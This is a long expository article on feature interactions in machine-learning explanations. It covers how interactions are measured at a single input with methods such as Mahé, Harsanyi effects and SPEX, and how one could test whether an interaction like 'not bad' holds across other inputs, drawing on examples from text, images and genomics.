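# Testing whether a feature interaction found at one input holds across a model

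## Feature interactions and how one is found at a single input

A feature interaction is a joint effect of two or more input features on a model's output that cannot be written as a sum of effects that each leave out at least one of those features. The features may be the words of a sentence, the patches of an image or the columns of a table. *Interpretable machine learning models via feature interaction discovery* (Tsang, 2020) gives the example of a student's test score, which may depend on age and alertness, while how much alertness helps may itself depend on age. In f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₁x₂, the product term w₃x₁x₂ is the interaction. The other two terms are main effects, the parts of the output that each feature contributes by itself.

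Researchers study feature interactions mostly to explain predictions. Modern models are too complicated to read directly, so people who want to know why a model gave a certain output usually ask about one input at a time, such as a film review or an X-ray. A local explanation is based on that input and variants of it within a set distance. Many methods return interactions as local explanations. For example, one might report that "not" and "bad" together raise a review's sentiment score. Testing whether the pair has the same effect in another review requires knowing what the local finding consists of.

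### Why a score for each word fails

The commonest kind of explanation is an additive attribution. Each feature gets a number, and the numbers, together with a constant, add up to roughly the model's output:

φ(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ + b

For text, xᵢ is 1 when word i is present and 0 when it is missing, and wᵢxᵢ is that word's score. LIME, a widely used method from 2016, fits such a formula to the model's outputs on altered copies of the input. SHAP, from 2017, uses Shapley values as its scores, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a payoff among players.

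Suppose a sentiment classifier gives these scores to a two-word text and its reduced versions (the numbers are invented):

| Words present | Sentiment score |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.1 |
| "not" | −0.2 |
| "bad" | −0.7 |
| "not" and "bad" | 0.5 |

Adding "not" alone lowers the score by 0.3, and adding "bad" alone lowers it by 0.8. If the two effects added up, "not bad" would score −1.0, but it scores 0.5. Using least squares to find the two word scores that best fit all four rows gives +0.45 for "not" and −0.05 for "bad", and the formula still misses every row by 0.375. It is also strange that these scores make "not" positive and "bad" nearly neutral.

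The same thing happens with real classifiers. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words assign positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails", yet hiding "never" turns the classifier's score from positive to negative. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) gives a starker example, a network whose output is high when exactly one of two features is on. Integrated Gradients, a standard attribution method based on derivatives, assigns the same feature scores when both features are off as when both are on. The output is low in both cases, but for different reasons, which the single-feature scores do not distinguish.

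### The second difference and its extension to larger groups

Write v(S) for the model's output when only the features in the set S are present, and v(∅) for the output when none are. The second difference of features i and j is

v(ij) − v(i) − v(j) + v(∅).

For the invented classifier this comes to 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.7 + 0.1 = 1.5, which is the gap between the actual score of 0.5 and the −1.0 that the separate effects predict. The last term adds back the starting score, because v(i) and v(j) each contain it and subtracting both removes it once too often. When the second difference is zero, two word scores and a constant reproduce all four rows exactly. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, in *How does This Interaction Affect Me?* (2020), describe the test geometrically. The four outputs are points at different heights above the corners of a rectangle, and the features interact if no plane passes through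 all four points.

The sign of the second difference can differ from the sentiment of the phrase. Suppose "bad" alone gives −0.7 as before, "awful" alone gives −0.8, and the two together give −1.0. The second difference is −1.0 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.1 = +0.6. It is positive, even though the phrase is negative, because the second word lowers the output less than it would alone. Tsang and colleagues therefore separate the strength of an interaction from its attribution. They detect interactions with the squared second difference, then attribute to the pair the output with only those two words present minus the output with no words present. That gives −1.1 for "bad, awful" and +0.4 for "not bad". A claim about an interaction's polarity, the sign of its attribution, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these quantities the sign comes from.

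Interactions can involve more than two features. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, define the general case as follows: the features in a group interact if the model's function cannot be written as a sum of functions each of which leaves out one member of the group. In x₁x₂ + sin(x₂ + x₃ + x₄), for example, features 1 and 2 interact as a pair and features 2, 3 and 4 as a triple. The Harsanyi formula, which also comes from game theory, measures the effect of a group of any size:

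I(S) = Σ over T⊆S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T)

The sum runs over every subset T of the group, and the sign alternates with the number of features left out. For a pair it is the second difference. For three features it is

I(ijk) = v(ijk) − v(ij) − v(ik) − v(jk) + v(i) + v(j) + v(k) − v(∅).

The eight terms can be regrouped as the second difference of i and j with k present, minus the second difference with k absent. A three-way interaction is therefore the amount by which k changes the interaction of i and j. If "not" and "bad" interact differently when "bland" is in the sentence, that difference is the Harsanyi effect of all three words.

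The Harsanyi effects of all subsets of the input's features sum to the model's output. In the two-word example, the effects are 0.1 for the empty set, −0.3 for "not", −0.8 for "bad" and 1.5 for the pair, which total 0.5. In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) illustrate the idea with "he is a green hand", where "green" and "hand" jointly push a network towards the meaning "beginner" and hiding either word removes the effect. They also warn that the effects sum to the output for any function, so the sum cannot show that a network uses these groups of features, and I(S) might be only a mathematical transformation of the output.

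### What stands in for a missing word

All of these formulas need the model's output with some features absent, but most models cannot handle missing features. The usual remedy is masking, which replaces each absent feature with a baseline value that is supposed to carry no information. Li and Zhang use the average over all samples for tables and some image data, zero for the pixels of handwritten digits, and the centre of the cloud for three-dimensional point clouds. For text, Tsang and colleagues replace each masked word with an underscore, and Kang and colleagues use a special mask token.

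None of these baselines is neutral in every setting. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that in images, average or zero values can add uniform grey or black dots, which the model may treat as content, and blurring removes fine detail but leaves coarse shapes in place. The same paper recommends the mask token for text, on the ground that it cancels a word's meaning without producing unnatural input. This is more plausible for a model such as BERT, whose training included the token, than for a model trained without it. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) offers some reassurance that results don't depend heavily on the baseline, since swapping word removal for attention masking or token substitution changed its interaction-recognition score by at most 0.05 in every setting. Still, a second difference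 always compares the words with whatever replaced them, so two studies with different baselines have not measured quite the same thing.

### One local method, step by step

With n features there are 2ⁿ subsets, over a million for a twenty-word sentence, so practical methods sample subsets rather than compute every Harsanyi effect of a real input. *Can I Trust You More?* (Tsang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) introduced one such method, Mahé, which is worth following in detail because the paper also examines whether local findings carry over to other inputs.

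Mahé starts from a neighbourhood of the explained input, which is all inputs within a distance ε of it. Tsang and colleagues used edit distance for their sentiment model. Mahé then draws random variants from the neighbourhood and gives more weight to those closer to the original. To vary a sentence, it picks a number of words at random, up to a limit set by ε, and switches them off. For real models, Tsang and colleagues drew 5,000 variants per input and ran the model under study on each one, which produced a table of altered sentences and scores.

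Mahé then trains a small neural network to predict the scores from the on-off pattern of the words. This network has three hidden layers, of 50, 30 and 10 units, and a penalty on large weights that pushes unneeded connections towards zero. Mahé uses this network because its weights can be inspected, even if the original model's can't be.

Reading the interacting groups from those weights is the job of Neural Interaction Detection, the algorithm in the 2017 paper by Tsang and colleagues. It rests on a simple observation. Features whose paths through a network meet only in the final sum cannot interact, since a sum is additive by definition; to interact they must feed into a common hidden unit, where a nonlinear function acts on their combination. The algorithm looks at the units of the first hidden layer. At unit r, it gives a group of features 𝓘 the strength

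ω_r(𝓘) = z_r · μ(|W_{r,𝓘}|),

where W_{r,𝓘} holds the weights from the group's features into the unit, and μ is a kind of average that drops to zero if any one of those weights is zero. The factor z_r measures how strongly the unit can affect the output; it comes from multiplying together the absolute weights of all later layers. At each unit the algorithm considers only the two features with the largest weights, then the three largest, and so on, and it adds up the strengths that a group collects across units. The result is a ranked list of groups of any size, without a search through every subset.

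The last stage produces the explanation. Mahé fits a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original one within the neighbourhood:

φ_K(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₚxₚ + b + g₁(x_𝓘₁) + … + g_K(x_𝓘_K)

Mahé first fits the same linear part as LIME, then freezes it and adds one term per interacting group, starting with the strongest. Each term g is a small network that takes only the words of its group and learns from the linear part's remaining errors. The value of the term at the explained input is the interaction's attribution, and its sign is the polarity. Mahé stops adding terms when they no longer improve predictions on held-out variants by a set margin.

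In the invented "not bad" example, the best linear fit left errors of size 0.375, positive when both words or neither were present and negative when only one was. A term trained on those errors would reach +0.375 at "not bad", which has the same sign as the second difference and a quarter of its size. In a longer sentence, with weighted variants and several terms, the term's value matches the second difference less closely.

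### What the interaction terms added

Tsang and colleagues tested the surrogate on variants not used to train it, for 40 randomly chosen inputs per model and ten runs on each. One of the models was Sentiment-LSTM, a two-layer recurrent network trained on short film-review sentences of about sixteen words. Its surrogate's mean squared error was 0.101 with no interaction terms, 0.056 with one, and 0.024 at the last level. These averages cover only the runs in which the method detected an interaction, which were at least 80 per cent of the total. The added terms must have captured joint effects of words, because a word that is either on or off has no curved effect of its own to fit.

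The gain varied for other models. A translation model's error in predicting whether the French word *cet* would appear fell from 0.25 to 0.06 with a single term. This error is one minus the area under the ROC curve, a measure of ranking. An image classifier's mean squared error fell from 0.25 to 0.22 with one term and to 0.16 at the last level. Each figure has an uncertainty of 0.05 to 0.07, which is larger than the first drop. All these models date from 2018 or earlier and are much smaller than today's language models.

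Tsang and colleagues analysed the sentence "the film is really not so much bad as bland". The linear surrogate explained 62 per cent of the variance in the model's output around it. Adding the group "not, bad" raised that to 75 per cent, and adding "not, bad, bland" at the next level raised it to 92 per cent. The sentence does not praise the film, and they use it to illustrate that a positive interaction between "not" and "bad" does not guarantee a positive prediction. The large gain from the three-word group suggests that "bland" changes the joint effect of the other two words in this one sentence.

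A better fit does not prove that the groups are the right ones. Tsang and colleagues grant that the detection step has no guarantee, and two of them later reported weak results for it. In the 2020 comparison by Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, Neural Interaction Detection ranked the true pairs almost perfectly on one artificial function (0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) but scored only 0.54 to 0.56 on three functions built from logical conjunctions of up to twenty features. Those functions suited the rival method in the same paper, so the contrast may overstate the weakness. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu also object that Mahé's attributions are unidentifiable. When groups overlap, as "not, bad" and "not, bad, bland" do, different ways of dividing the credit between the terms can fit the same outputs.

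### Other measures, and current ones for language models

Archipelago, the rival method, computes the second difference directly from the model in two contexts, where context means everything in the input except the interacting features. One context leaves the rest of the sentence intact, and the other replaces it with baseline values. Integrated Hessians, by Janizek and colleagues, instead accumulates second derivatives along a path from the baseline to the input, and handles only pairs. They applied it to "this movie was not bad" on two classifiers. DistilBERT, a transformer, rated the sentence positive with 98.2 per cent confidence and had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A convolutional network rated it negative with 97.6 per cent confidence and had mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". Interactions therefore depend on the model, not on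 English grammar alone.

Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices average the second difference over contexts made by masking different parts of the rest of the input. The number of contexts doubles with every extra word, which makes the indices hard to compute for long inputs. Computation also limits Mahé, which Tsang and colleagues advise using with fewer than 100 features. SPEX, by Kang and colleagues, can handle about 1,000. It assumes that only a few interactions matter and finds them with a sparse Fourier transform. It chooses the masks using an error-correcting code, so that a decoding algorithm can identify the important groups of features. (For a pair, the Fourier coefficient is a quarter of the average second difference over all masked contexts.) *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) supports the assumption, reporting that a small share of the possible interactions carries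 most of the effect in recent models such as Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that SPEX's tests cover only a handful of datasets.

SPEX still needs about 20,000 model runs to explain one input of 100 features. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut this about tenfold. They noticed that large interacting groups in language models usually contain smaller interacting groups, a pattern that boosted decision trees learn well. They therefore fit such trees to the masked outputs and read the interactions from the trees. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which also begins with trees, computes their interaction indices exactly, and then, where this helps, corrects for the difference between the trees and the model. Across 54 datasets,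 its error was lower than ProxySPEX's, often by orders of magnitude.

That error is the distance between an estimate and the true index for one input, so reducing it gives a more exact number for that input. These methods may run the model many times, but always on versions of a single text. The Shapley index for "not" and "bad" averages over a huge number of contexts, all of them the same sentence with words hidden, and Mahé's 5,000 variants all lie within ε of the original. Butler and colleagues accordingly describe their interactions as local, meaning specific to one input. A global explanation would also have to hold outside the neighbourhood, in reviews of other films, at other lengths, and with other words around the pair. All the evidence so far comes from one neighbourhood, so it doesn't show whether "not" and "bad" still push the score up in those other reviews.

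## Stating what is supposed to hold elsewhere

When researchers say that an interaction generalises or transfers, they can mean at least four things. If "not" and "bad" interact in one film review, the claim might be that they also interact in other reviews, that the interaction keeps its sign there, that it keeps roughly its size, or that knowing about it lets someone predict how the model will score those reviews. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a study can support one while leaving the others open.

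### Four claims and the evidence for each

The weakest claim is that the interaction also exists at other inputs. Testing this requires other inputs with the same features and a threshold below which an effect counts as absent, since few second differences in a real network are exactly zero. Li and Zhang set the threshold at a fraction of the largest effect in the same input. They listed the groups of features that most often passed it within a category, then measured what share of each sample's salient groups were on the list. Lists of 30 to 100 groups usually covered at least 60 to 80 per cent.

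Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, ran a similar test on 50 photographs of people wearing glasses, each divided into nine parts such as the nose and the left eye, and on 100 three-dimensional models of motorbikes, also divided into nine parts. A list of 100 effects covered 83.0 per cent of the salient effects in the faces and 68.7 per cent of those in the motorbikes. Nine parts allow about a thousand effects (the study counts two kinds for each group of parts), so a random list of 100 would cover about a tenth. The results still somewhat overstate the support for the claim, because the list seems to have been tested on the same samples it was drawn from, and the count includes the effects of single parts, which are not interactions in the sense used here.

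The choice of threshold also affects whether an interaction counts as holding elsewhere. Suppose "not" and "bad" have a joint effect of 0.3 in two reviews, and the threshold is 5 per cent of the largest effect in each review. If the largest effect is 2 in the first review and 8 in the second, the thresholds are 0.1 and 0.4. The interaction then counts only in the first review, although its effect is the same in both.

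Testing the sign means computing the attribution in every input where the interaction exists and counting the positive and negative cases. Li and Zhang measured this separately from coverage. An interaction can have low coverage and a consistent sign, for example if it appears in only three reviews out of a hundred but is positive in all three. It can also appear in all hundred and be positive in only half.

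A claim about the size of an effect needs the whole distribution of attributions. If "not" and "bad" together add 1.5 to the score of one review and 0.02 to another, the sign is the same, but the second effect is negligible. Li and Zhang report that an interaction usually has similar effects on different samples. In their motorbike data, the light, front wheel and middle frame had a positive joint effect on all five samples shown. They judge this similarity from histograms rather than a measure of spread.

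Knowing that an interaction holds in another input isn't enough to predict the output, because the output also depends on the rest of that input, as in "not so much bad as bland". Tsang and colleagues contrast interactions with Anchors, a 2018 method that looks for features sufficient to fix a prediction almost regardless of the rest of the input. If "not" and "bad" are an anchor, reviews containing both words nearly always get a positive rating, but a positive interaction between the words doesn't guarantee this.

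To test prediction, one would measure effects on some inputs, add them up for a new input, and compare the total with the model's output. Some published results resemble this test but don't apply effects measured on one input to another. Zhang and colleagues reproduce model outputs almost exactly with 100 effects per input (an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit), but they calculate the effects from masked copies of the same input whose outputs they then reproduce. Li and Zhang's shared list specifies only which groups to add up, and the effects are recalculated for each input. With text, the test is often impossible because a new review contains words that the old one gave no information about.

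The mathematics of the effects doesn't guarantee any of the four claims. Li and Zhang trained networks on a table of wifi signal strengths with random labels on some of the training rows. With enough wrong labels, the shared list covered far fewer of the salient groups, and signs became less consistent. The effects still summed exactly to the output on each input, as they do for any function. The effects can therefore fully account for one prediction even if the groups involved matter on no other input.

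Zhang and colleagues also use "generalisable" in another sense. They split a set of training images in half and trained the same kind of network on each half. An interaction in one network counts as generalisable if the other network has a salient effect of the same sign for the same parts of the same image. By this measure, 42.7 per cent of the positive interaction effect and 31.6 per cent of the negative effect were generalisable. This measure compares two models on one input, so it cannot show whether an interaction found at one input holds at another in the same model.

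### Mahé's definition of a global explanation

The Mahé paper sets a strict standard. Let E be an explanation that is true of a model f at an input x and depends only on inputs within distance ε of x. Tsang and colleagues call E global if it meets two conditions:

1. E is true of f at every input in the model's domain, including inputs farther than ε from x.
2. There is some input x′ at which a local modification of f, one made only within distance ε of x′, changes E at every input, while E continues to meet condition 1.

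Their example is a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with the attributions w₁x₁ and w₂x₂ as its local explanation. The attributions follow the same formulas at every input, so condition 1 holds. Changing w₁ to w₁′ changes the first attribution to w₁′x₁ at every input, so condition 2 also holds.

Condition 2 excludes models that agree with the explanation everywhere by coincidence. A model might have one set of weights for short reviews and another for long ones, and the two sets might happen to be equal. The explanation w₁x₁ would then be true of every review, but changing the weight for short reviews would not change the model's output for long ones, because the model stores the rule twice. Inputs and outputs alone cannot distinguish this model from one that stores the rule once, which is why Tsang and colleagues fine-tune the model around one input and look for changes elsewhere.

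The linear example also shows that E has to be a rule for calculating the attribution, because only the rule is the same at every input. The attribution itself, w₁x₁, doubles when x₁ doubles and changes sign when x₁ does. If E were the statement "the attribution of x₁ is positive", it would fail condition 1 even in this model, as long as x₁ can be negative.

Tsang and colleagues, however, call an interaction context-free if its attribution generally has the same sign wherever the interaction exists locally. They accept that no experiment can show an explanation to be true of all inputs, so they look for evidence on a representative set.

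This claim is much weaker than Definition 1. It leaves out size and prediction, and it applies only where the interaction exists. If Mahé fails to detect "not, bad" in a review that contains both words, that review isn't counted. The paper's tables give the number of sentences in which Mahé found each pair, but not the number in which both words occurred. A pair that interacted in only a tenth of the sentences containing both words could still pass as context-free. The phrase "in general" also doesn't specify how many exceptions are allowed.

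### How the rest of the input changes a pair's effect

The other words in a review can change what "not" and "bad" do together, and the Harsanyi effects show exactly when this happens. Let T be a set of other features that are present. The second difference of i and j in context T is

Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T∪{i,j}) − v(T∪{i}) − v(T∪{j}) + v(T).

Each of these outputs is the sum of the Harsanyi effects of all the groups present, so one can replace each v with its sum and see which effects survive. The effect of a group with neither i nor j occurs in all four sums, twice with a plus and twice with a minus, and cancels. If a group contains i but not j, its effect occurs only in the sums for v(T∪{i,j}) and v(T∪{i}), which have opposite signs, so it cancels too. The same goes for j without i. The effect of a group containing both features occurs only in the sum for v(T∪{i,j}), and nothing cancels it. This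 leaves

Δᵢⱼ(T) = Σ over R⊆T of I({i,j}∪R),

an identity that also appears in *GRALIS* (2026).

When R is empty, the term is I(ij), which is the same in every context. All the other terms belong to larger groups that contain the pair. If those terms are all zero, the pair has the same effect in every context. If some are not, let {i,j}∪R be a smallest larger group with a nonzero term. In context R, the pair's second difference differs from I(ij) by that term. A pair's effect therefore varies between contexts exactly when some higher-order interaction containing the pair is nonzero.

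Suppose I(12) = +2 and I(123) = −3, and no other interaction contains both features 1 and 2. The pair's effect is then +2 without feature 3 and 2 − 3 = −1 with it. For example, features 1 and 2 might be the words "not" and "bad", and feature 3 a word such as "bland".

Methods can then disagree about the sign even at a single input. For an input that consists of these three features, the Harsanyi effect of the pair is +2, because it is computed with everything outside the pair hidden. The second difference with feature 3 left in place is −1. The Shapley and Banzhaf indices average over contexts, so both are +0.5. All three numbers are correct, but they describe different contexts. Anyone who claims that "the interaction is positive" has to specify the context before the claim can be checked at another input.

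The same problem affects scores that summarise a whole model. Let feature 3 be present in two thirds of inputs. The pair's mean effect is then (1/3)(2) + (2/3)(−1) = 0, and its mean absolute effect is (1/3)(2) + (2/3)(1) = 4/3. A pair whose effect never varied could have the same mean absolute effect:

| | Pair that reverses | Pair that never varies |
|---|---|---|
| Effect without feature 3 | +2 | +4/3 |
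| Effect with feature 3 | −1 | +4/3 |
| Mean effect | 0 | +4/3 |
| Mean absolute effect | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| Share of inputs with a positive effect | 1/3 | 1 |

Scores of this kind are common. *Learning nonlinear interactions and cross-feature couplings with product-unit residual networks* (2026) measures a pair's strength by the mean absolute second difference over many inputs, each compared with a reference input. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) averages absolute values over pairs of features as well as over inputs. *ORACLE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses a root mean square, which also discards the sign. These scores suit ranking interactions by strength, but a high score is not evidence that a sign found at one input holds at others. The plain mean misleads in the opposite way, since positive and negative values can cancel to give 0 for a pair that interacts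 at every input.

Laboratory measurements also show interactions that change with context. *The Context-Dependence of Mutations* (Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan, 2016) analyses three mutations, two in a protein and one in the short peptide that it binds. It uses the binding energy for all eight combinations, so no context is missing. One of the protein mutations interacts with the peptide mutation by −2.33 kilocalories per mole in the original protein, but by only about −0.67 when the other protein mutation is present.

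The two protein mutations also interact with each other, by −0.70 with the original peptide and about +0.96 with the mutated one. These effects have opposite signs and nearly cancel, so their average is 0.13, barely more than its measurement error of 0.12. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that the mutations act independently.

Poelwijk and colleagues also insist that researchers say what independence means before they measure departures from it. For a classifier, the meaning depends on the scale of the output. Suppose two words each add 2 to the log odds of a positive rating, log(p/(1−p)), and do not interact on that scale. In a context that starts at log odds of 0, the probability is 0.50 with neither word, 0.88 with one and 0.98 with both, so the second difference in probability is −0.28. In a context that starts at −4, the probabilities are 0.02, 0.12 and 0.50, and the second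 difference is +0.28. The words therefore interact in probability although they do not interact in log odds, and the sign of the interaction changes with the context. Li and Zhang suggest log odds as the output for classifiers, and Zhang and colleagues use them, so their findings need not hold for probabilities.

### Features that take many values

A word is either in a review or not, so "not" and "bad" have the same values in every review that contains them. Numerical features can vary from one input to another, which can change the sign of an interaction's attribution. For example, one of the artificial functions on which Tsang and colleagues tested Mahé contains the term 10x₁x₂, with both features ranging from −1 to 1. Against a baseline of zero, the pair's attribution is 10x₁x₂, which is +2.5 at (0.5, 0.5) and −2.5 at (−0.5, 0.5). If the values are spread evenly over the range, the attribution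 is positive for half of the inputs.

This interaction appears extremely context-dependent when judged by its sign, even though the function applies one fixed rule everywhere and no other feature affects it. Size is no better a criterion, because the attribution at (0.1, 0.1) is only 0.1.

The result depends on the baseline. With baseline values r₁ and r₂, the second difference is 10(x₁ − r₁)(x₂ − r₂). If both baselines are −1, neither factor can be negative. The two points that gave +2.5 and −2.5 now give +22.5 and +7.5, and the interaction passes the sign test everywhere, even though the function is the same.

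A claim about the rule itself is better. For the product 10x₁x₂, dividing the second difference by (x₁ − r₁)(x₂ − r₂) gives 10 for every input and baseline, provided neither bracket is zero. When the form of the rule is unknown, one can report a map of the interaction instead of a single number. Kim and colleagues divide each feature's range into bins and estimate, for each combination of bins, how far the model's output departs from the sum of the two features' separate effects. For 10x₁x₂, the map would be positive in two opposite corners and negative in the other two.

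A single map like this still averages over all the other features, so it could hide a reversal like the one feature 3 caused. To check, a researcher could draw one map from inputs where a third feature is low and another from inputs where it is high. If the maps match, the rule holds in both groups, even though the sign varies within each map.

### Recognising the same interaction in another input

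All of these claims assume that someone can recognise the interaction when it occurs again. For text, Tsang and colleagues identify an interaction by its words and their order, however many other words separate them. "This is not bad" and "this does not seem that bad" therefore contain the same pair, "not" and "bad".

This rule also matches "it's not long, but the acting is bad", where "not" has nothing to do with "bad". Most of the pairs that Mahé found were close together, with an average of 1.3 words between them, but "bad" and "worst" had an average of 5.5 words between them, so they were probably often in different phrases. The rule is narrow in other respects, because it treats "never bad" and "wasn't bad" as different interactions from "not bad", although a reader would understand all three in much the same way. For their translation model, Tsang and colleagues looked only at adjacent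 words, such as "this event".

Tsang and colleagues trained a network to predict how strongly a protein binds to a stretch of DNA, and studied the interaction between the six letters CACGTG. They counted it as the same interaction in another sequence only if the letters occupied the same positions. But they had deliberately trained the network on sequences that were not aligned, so the six letters appeared in various places in the training data. A test at fixed positions cannot show whether the letters have the same effect when they start one place further along.

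Images are harder still. Tsang and colleagues used superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels that an algorithm marks out separately for each image, about 30 to an image, so a patch in one photograph has no counterpart in the next. They say they could not extend their definition to images, even though convolutional networks can recognise an object in different places. Instead, they pasted the interacting patches from one image onto randomly chosen backgrounds. This changes the context but not the features, so it tests a claim about those particular pixels. It does not test whether, for example, an ear and a snout interact in photographs of other dogs.

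Zhang and colleagues could make that broader kind of claim because they labelled the same nine parts in every face, and another nine in every motorbike. The left eye in one photograph corresponds to the left eye in another, although the pixels differ. But someone has to label every image, and the network may not rely on the labelled parts.

In a table, features can be matched across rows by column, but the same columns can play different roles in different rows. Li and Zhang trained a network to recognise won games of noughts and crosses from the nine squares of the board. There are eight winning lines, and the three squares that decide one game may be irrelevant in another. They therefore compared boards won along the same line, such as the middle row. This makes the comparison fair, but a consistent result then applies only to wins along that line.

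Once the match, the context and the output scale are settled, the claim about "not" and "bad" could be that the second difference in the log odds of a positive rating, with all other words in place, is positive in at least 90% of film reviews where "not" comes before "bad" at any distance. This includes reviews where a detector finds nothing. If a fair sample of 100 such reviews had 60 positive second differences and 40 negative ones, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

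## Choosing the inputs to test on

A researcher can build such a sample by searching for reviews in which someone wrote "not" before "bad", or by inserting the two words into texts that lacked them. Searching yields natural language, but the researcher has more control over the rest of the text when inserting the words.

### Natural inputs

Tsang and colleagues searched for natural sentences to test their sentiment model, which was trained on film review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. To have enough sentences, they added IMDB reviews to the treebank's test set. Their method, Mahé, still detected some interactions far more often than others. It found "not, good" in 213 sentences, but "bad, worst" in only 44 and "never, off" in 36. For their translation model, they used WikiText-103, a large collection of Wikipedia text, and had 38 sentences for "this event" and 19 for "this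 effect".

They also limited the translation sentences to 15 words. They wanted to know which English words make the model write *cet*, a French form of "this" or "that", and a longer sentence is more likely to contain several words that could do so. The limit makes each result easier to interpret, but it leaves longer sentences untested.

Rarer combinations have few natural examples. *Predicting gene expression using millions of yeast promoters reveals cis-regulatory logic* describes this problem in genomics, where researchers study motifs, short DNA patterns that proteins bind to. The genome contains too few pairs of motifs to support statistically robust conclusions about how they work together.

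Even in a large sample of reviews, the words around a pair are not random. People who write "not bad" may also tend to write "surprisingly". If the pair raises the score only when "surprisingly" is present, and most of the collected reviews contain that word, the pair's effect will look consistent. A natural sample accurately measures the pair's effect in reviews as people write them, but it can't easily separate that effect from the influence of the words that usually accompany the pair.

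### Putting the features into new contexts

Tsang and colleagues put features into new contexts by pasting patches of one image onto others. The model was ResNet152, an image classifier, and the backgrounds were random photographs from the test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They used 40 backgrounds for each interaction and recorded how often its attribution kept the same sign. They report finding context-free interactions, but caution that some may be artefacts of the algorithm that cuts images into patches.

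Forty backgrounds are enough to expose an interaction that reverses often, but they can miss one that reverses occasionally. If the sign reverses in 5 per cent of backgrounds, the chance of seeing no reversal in 40 is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent. The composite pictures are also unlike ordinary photographs. A piece of a dog's face may lie across a bridge, with hard edges around it, and the classifier may respond differently to this than to a dog standing on a bridge.

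Researchers in genomics have developed the same idea much further. Koo, Majdandzic and colleagues (2021), in *Global importance analysis*, studied a network that predicts how strongly a protein binds to a strand of RNA. They insert a motif at a fixed position in N background sequences and average the change in the prediction:

Î = (1/N) Σₙ [f(xₙ with the motif) − f(xₙ)]

Koo and colleagues measured the motif's effect in seven kinds of background, using 1,000 sequences of 41 letters for each kind. The first kind drew every letter independently, using the letter frequencies at each position in the real data. The second shuffled the letters of real sequences, and the third shuffled them while preserving how often each letter follows another. The remaining four were real sequences, one set from each quarter of the range of measured binding strength.

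The same design can test joint effects. Koo and colleagues inserted one, two and then three copies of UGCAUG, the motif that the protein RBFOX1 binds to. When the copies were well apart, their effects on the prediction added up, so they did not interact. Two copies placed too close together did interact, with a combined effect smaller than the sum of their separate effects. For two different motifs, a researcher would compute the second difference in each background and keep all 1,000 values, not just their average.

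Koo and colleagues also designed sequences to test whether the network had learned that the protein VTS1 prefers its motif in the loop of a hairpin, a strand of RNA folded back on itself. In these sequences, positions 6 to 16 pair with positions 23 to 33, and the motif sits either in the loop or in the paired stem. The network predicted stronger binding when the motif was in the loop. Eleven matching pairs at exactly those positions would occur by chance about once in four million random sequences. Shorter hairpins are more common, but 1,000 random backgrounds would still be a poor way to discover this dependence on structure.

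Inserting motifs into backgrounds is now a standard operation in genomics software. *Tangermeme* (Schreiber, 2026) demonstrates it by inserting a ten-letter motif in the middle of 100 random sequences and comparing the predictions before and after. Each sequence has 2,114 letters, drawn with the same frequencies as in the human genome. *TSPTFBS 2.0*, a study of plant DNA, instead inserts each motif at five positions in 1,000 real sequences that have no binding site (the negative class). These backgrounds are realistic and less likely to contain a motif that already produces the effect.

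### What happens when the new context is real

In *Interpreting Cis-Regulatory Interactions from Large-Scale Deep Neural Networks for Genomics*, Toneyan and Koo (2023) compared real and scrambled contexts in Enformer, a network that reads about 393,000 letters of DNA and predicts, among other things, how active genes are. They took 4,527 sequences, each centred on the start of an active gene, kept the central 5,000 letters of each, and shuffled the rest ten times. The predicted activity fell in most cases.

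Toneyan and Koo then selected 203 sequences with a clear result. Shuffling the context removed more than 95 per cent of the gene's activity in 152 of them, changed it by less than 20 per cent in 40, and raised it by more than 50 per cent in 11. They called these contexts enhancing, neutral and silencing, respectively. They moved the start of every gene into the real contexts of the others, which makes about 41,000 combinations.

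Genes from neutral contexts mostly stayed active wherever they were moved. Genes from enhancing contexts lost half their activity on average when moved to another enhancing context, so two contexts with the same label were not interchangeable. These genes lost more activity in the other two kinds of context.

Another test placed each of 7,917 DNA segments next to its own gene in an otherwise shuffled sequence. Many segments from enhancing contexts had only small effects on their own. Segments from neutral and silencing contexts had larger effects than in their original surroundings, which Toneyan and Koo attribute to competition between segments in those surroundings. These tests measure what one segment adds to a gene's activity, which is not a full second difference. But they show that an effect can shrink or grow when the context is shuffled, so a result from shuffled backgrounds can't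 replace one from real inputs.

### Sampling the surrounding words

Shuffling can produce a plausible strand of RNA but not a plausible review. In *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) wanted to measure a phrase's importance independently of the words around it, but many phrases occur too rarely in a corpus to average over real examples. They therefore trained a language model on the corpus and used it to generate the neighbouring words. For each phrase, they sampled 20 versions of the 10 adjacent words, masked the phrase in each, and averaged the change in the classifier's score.

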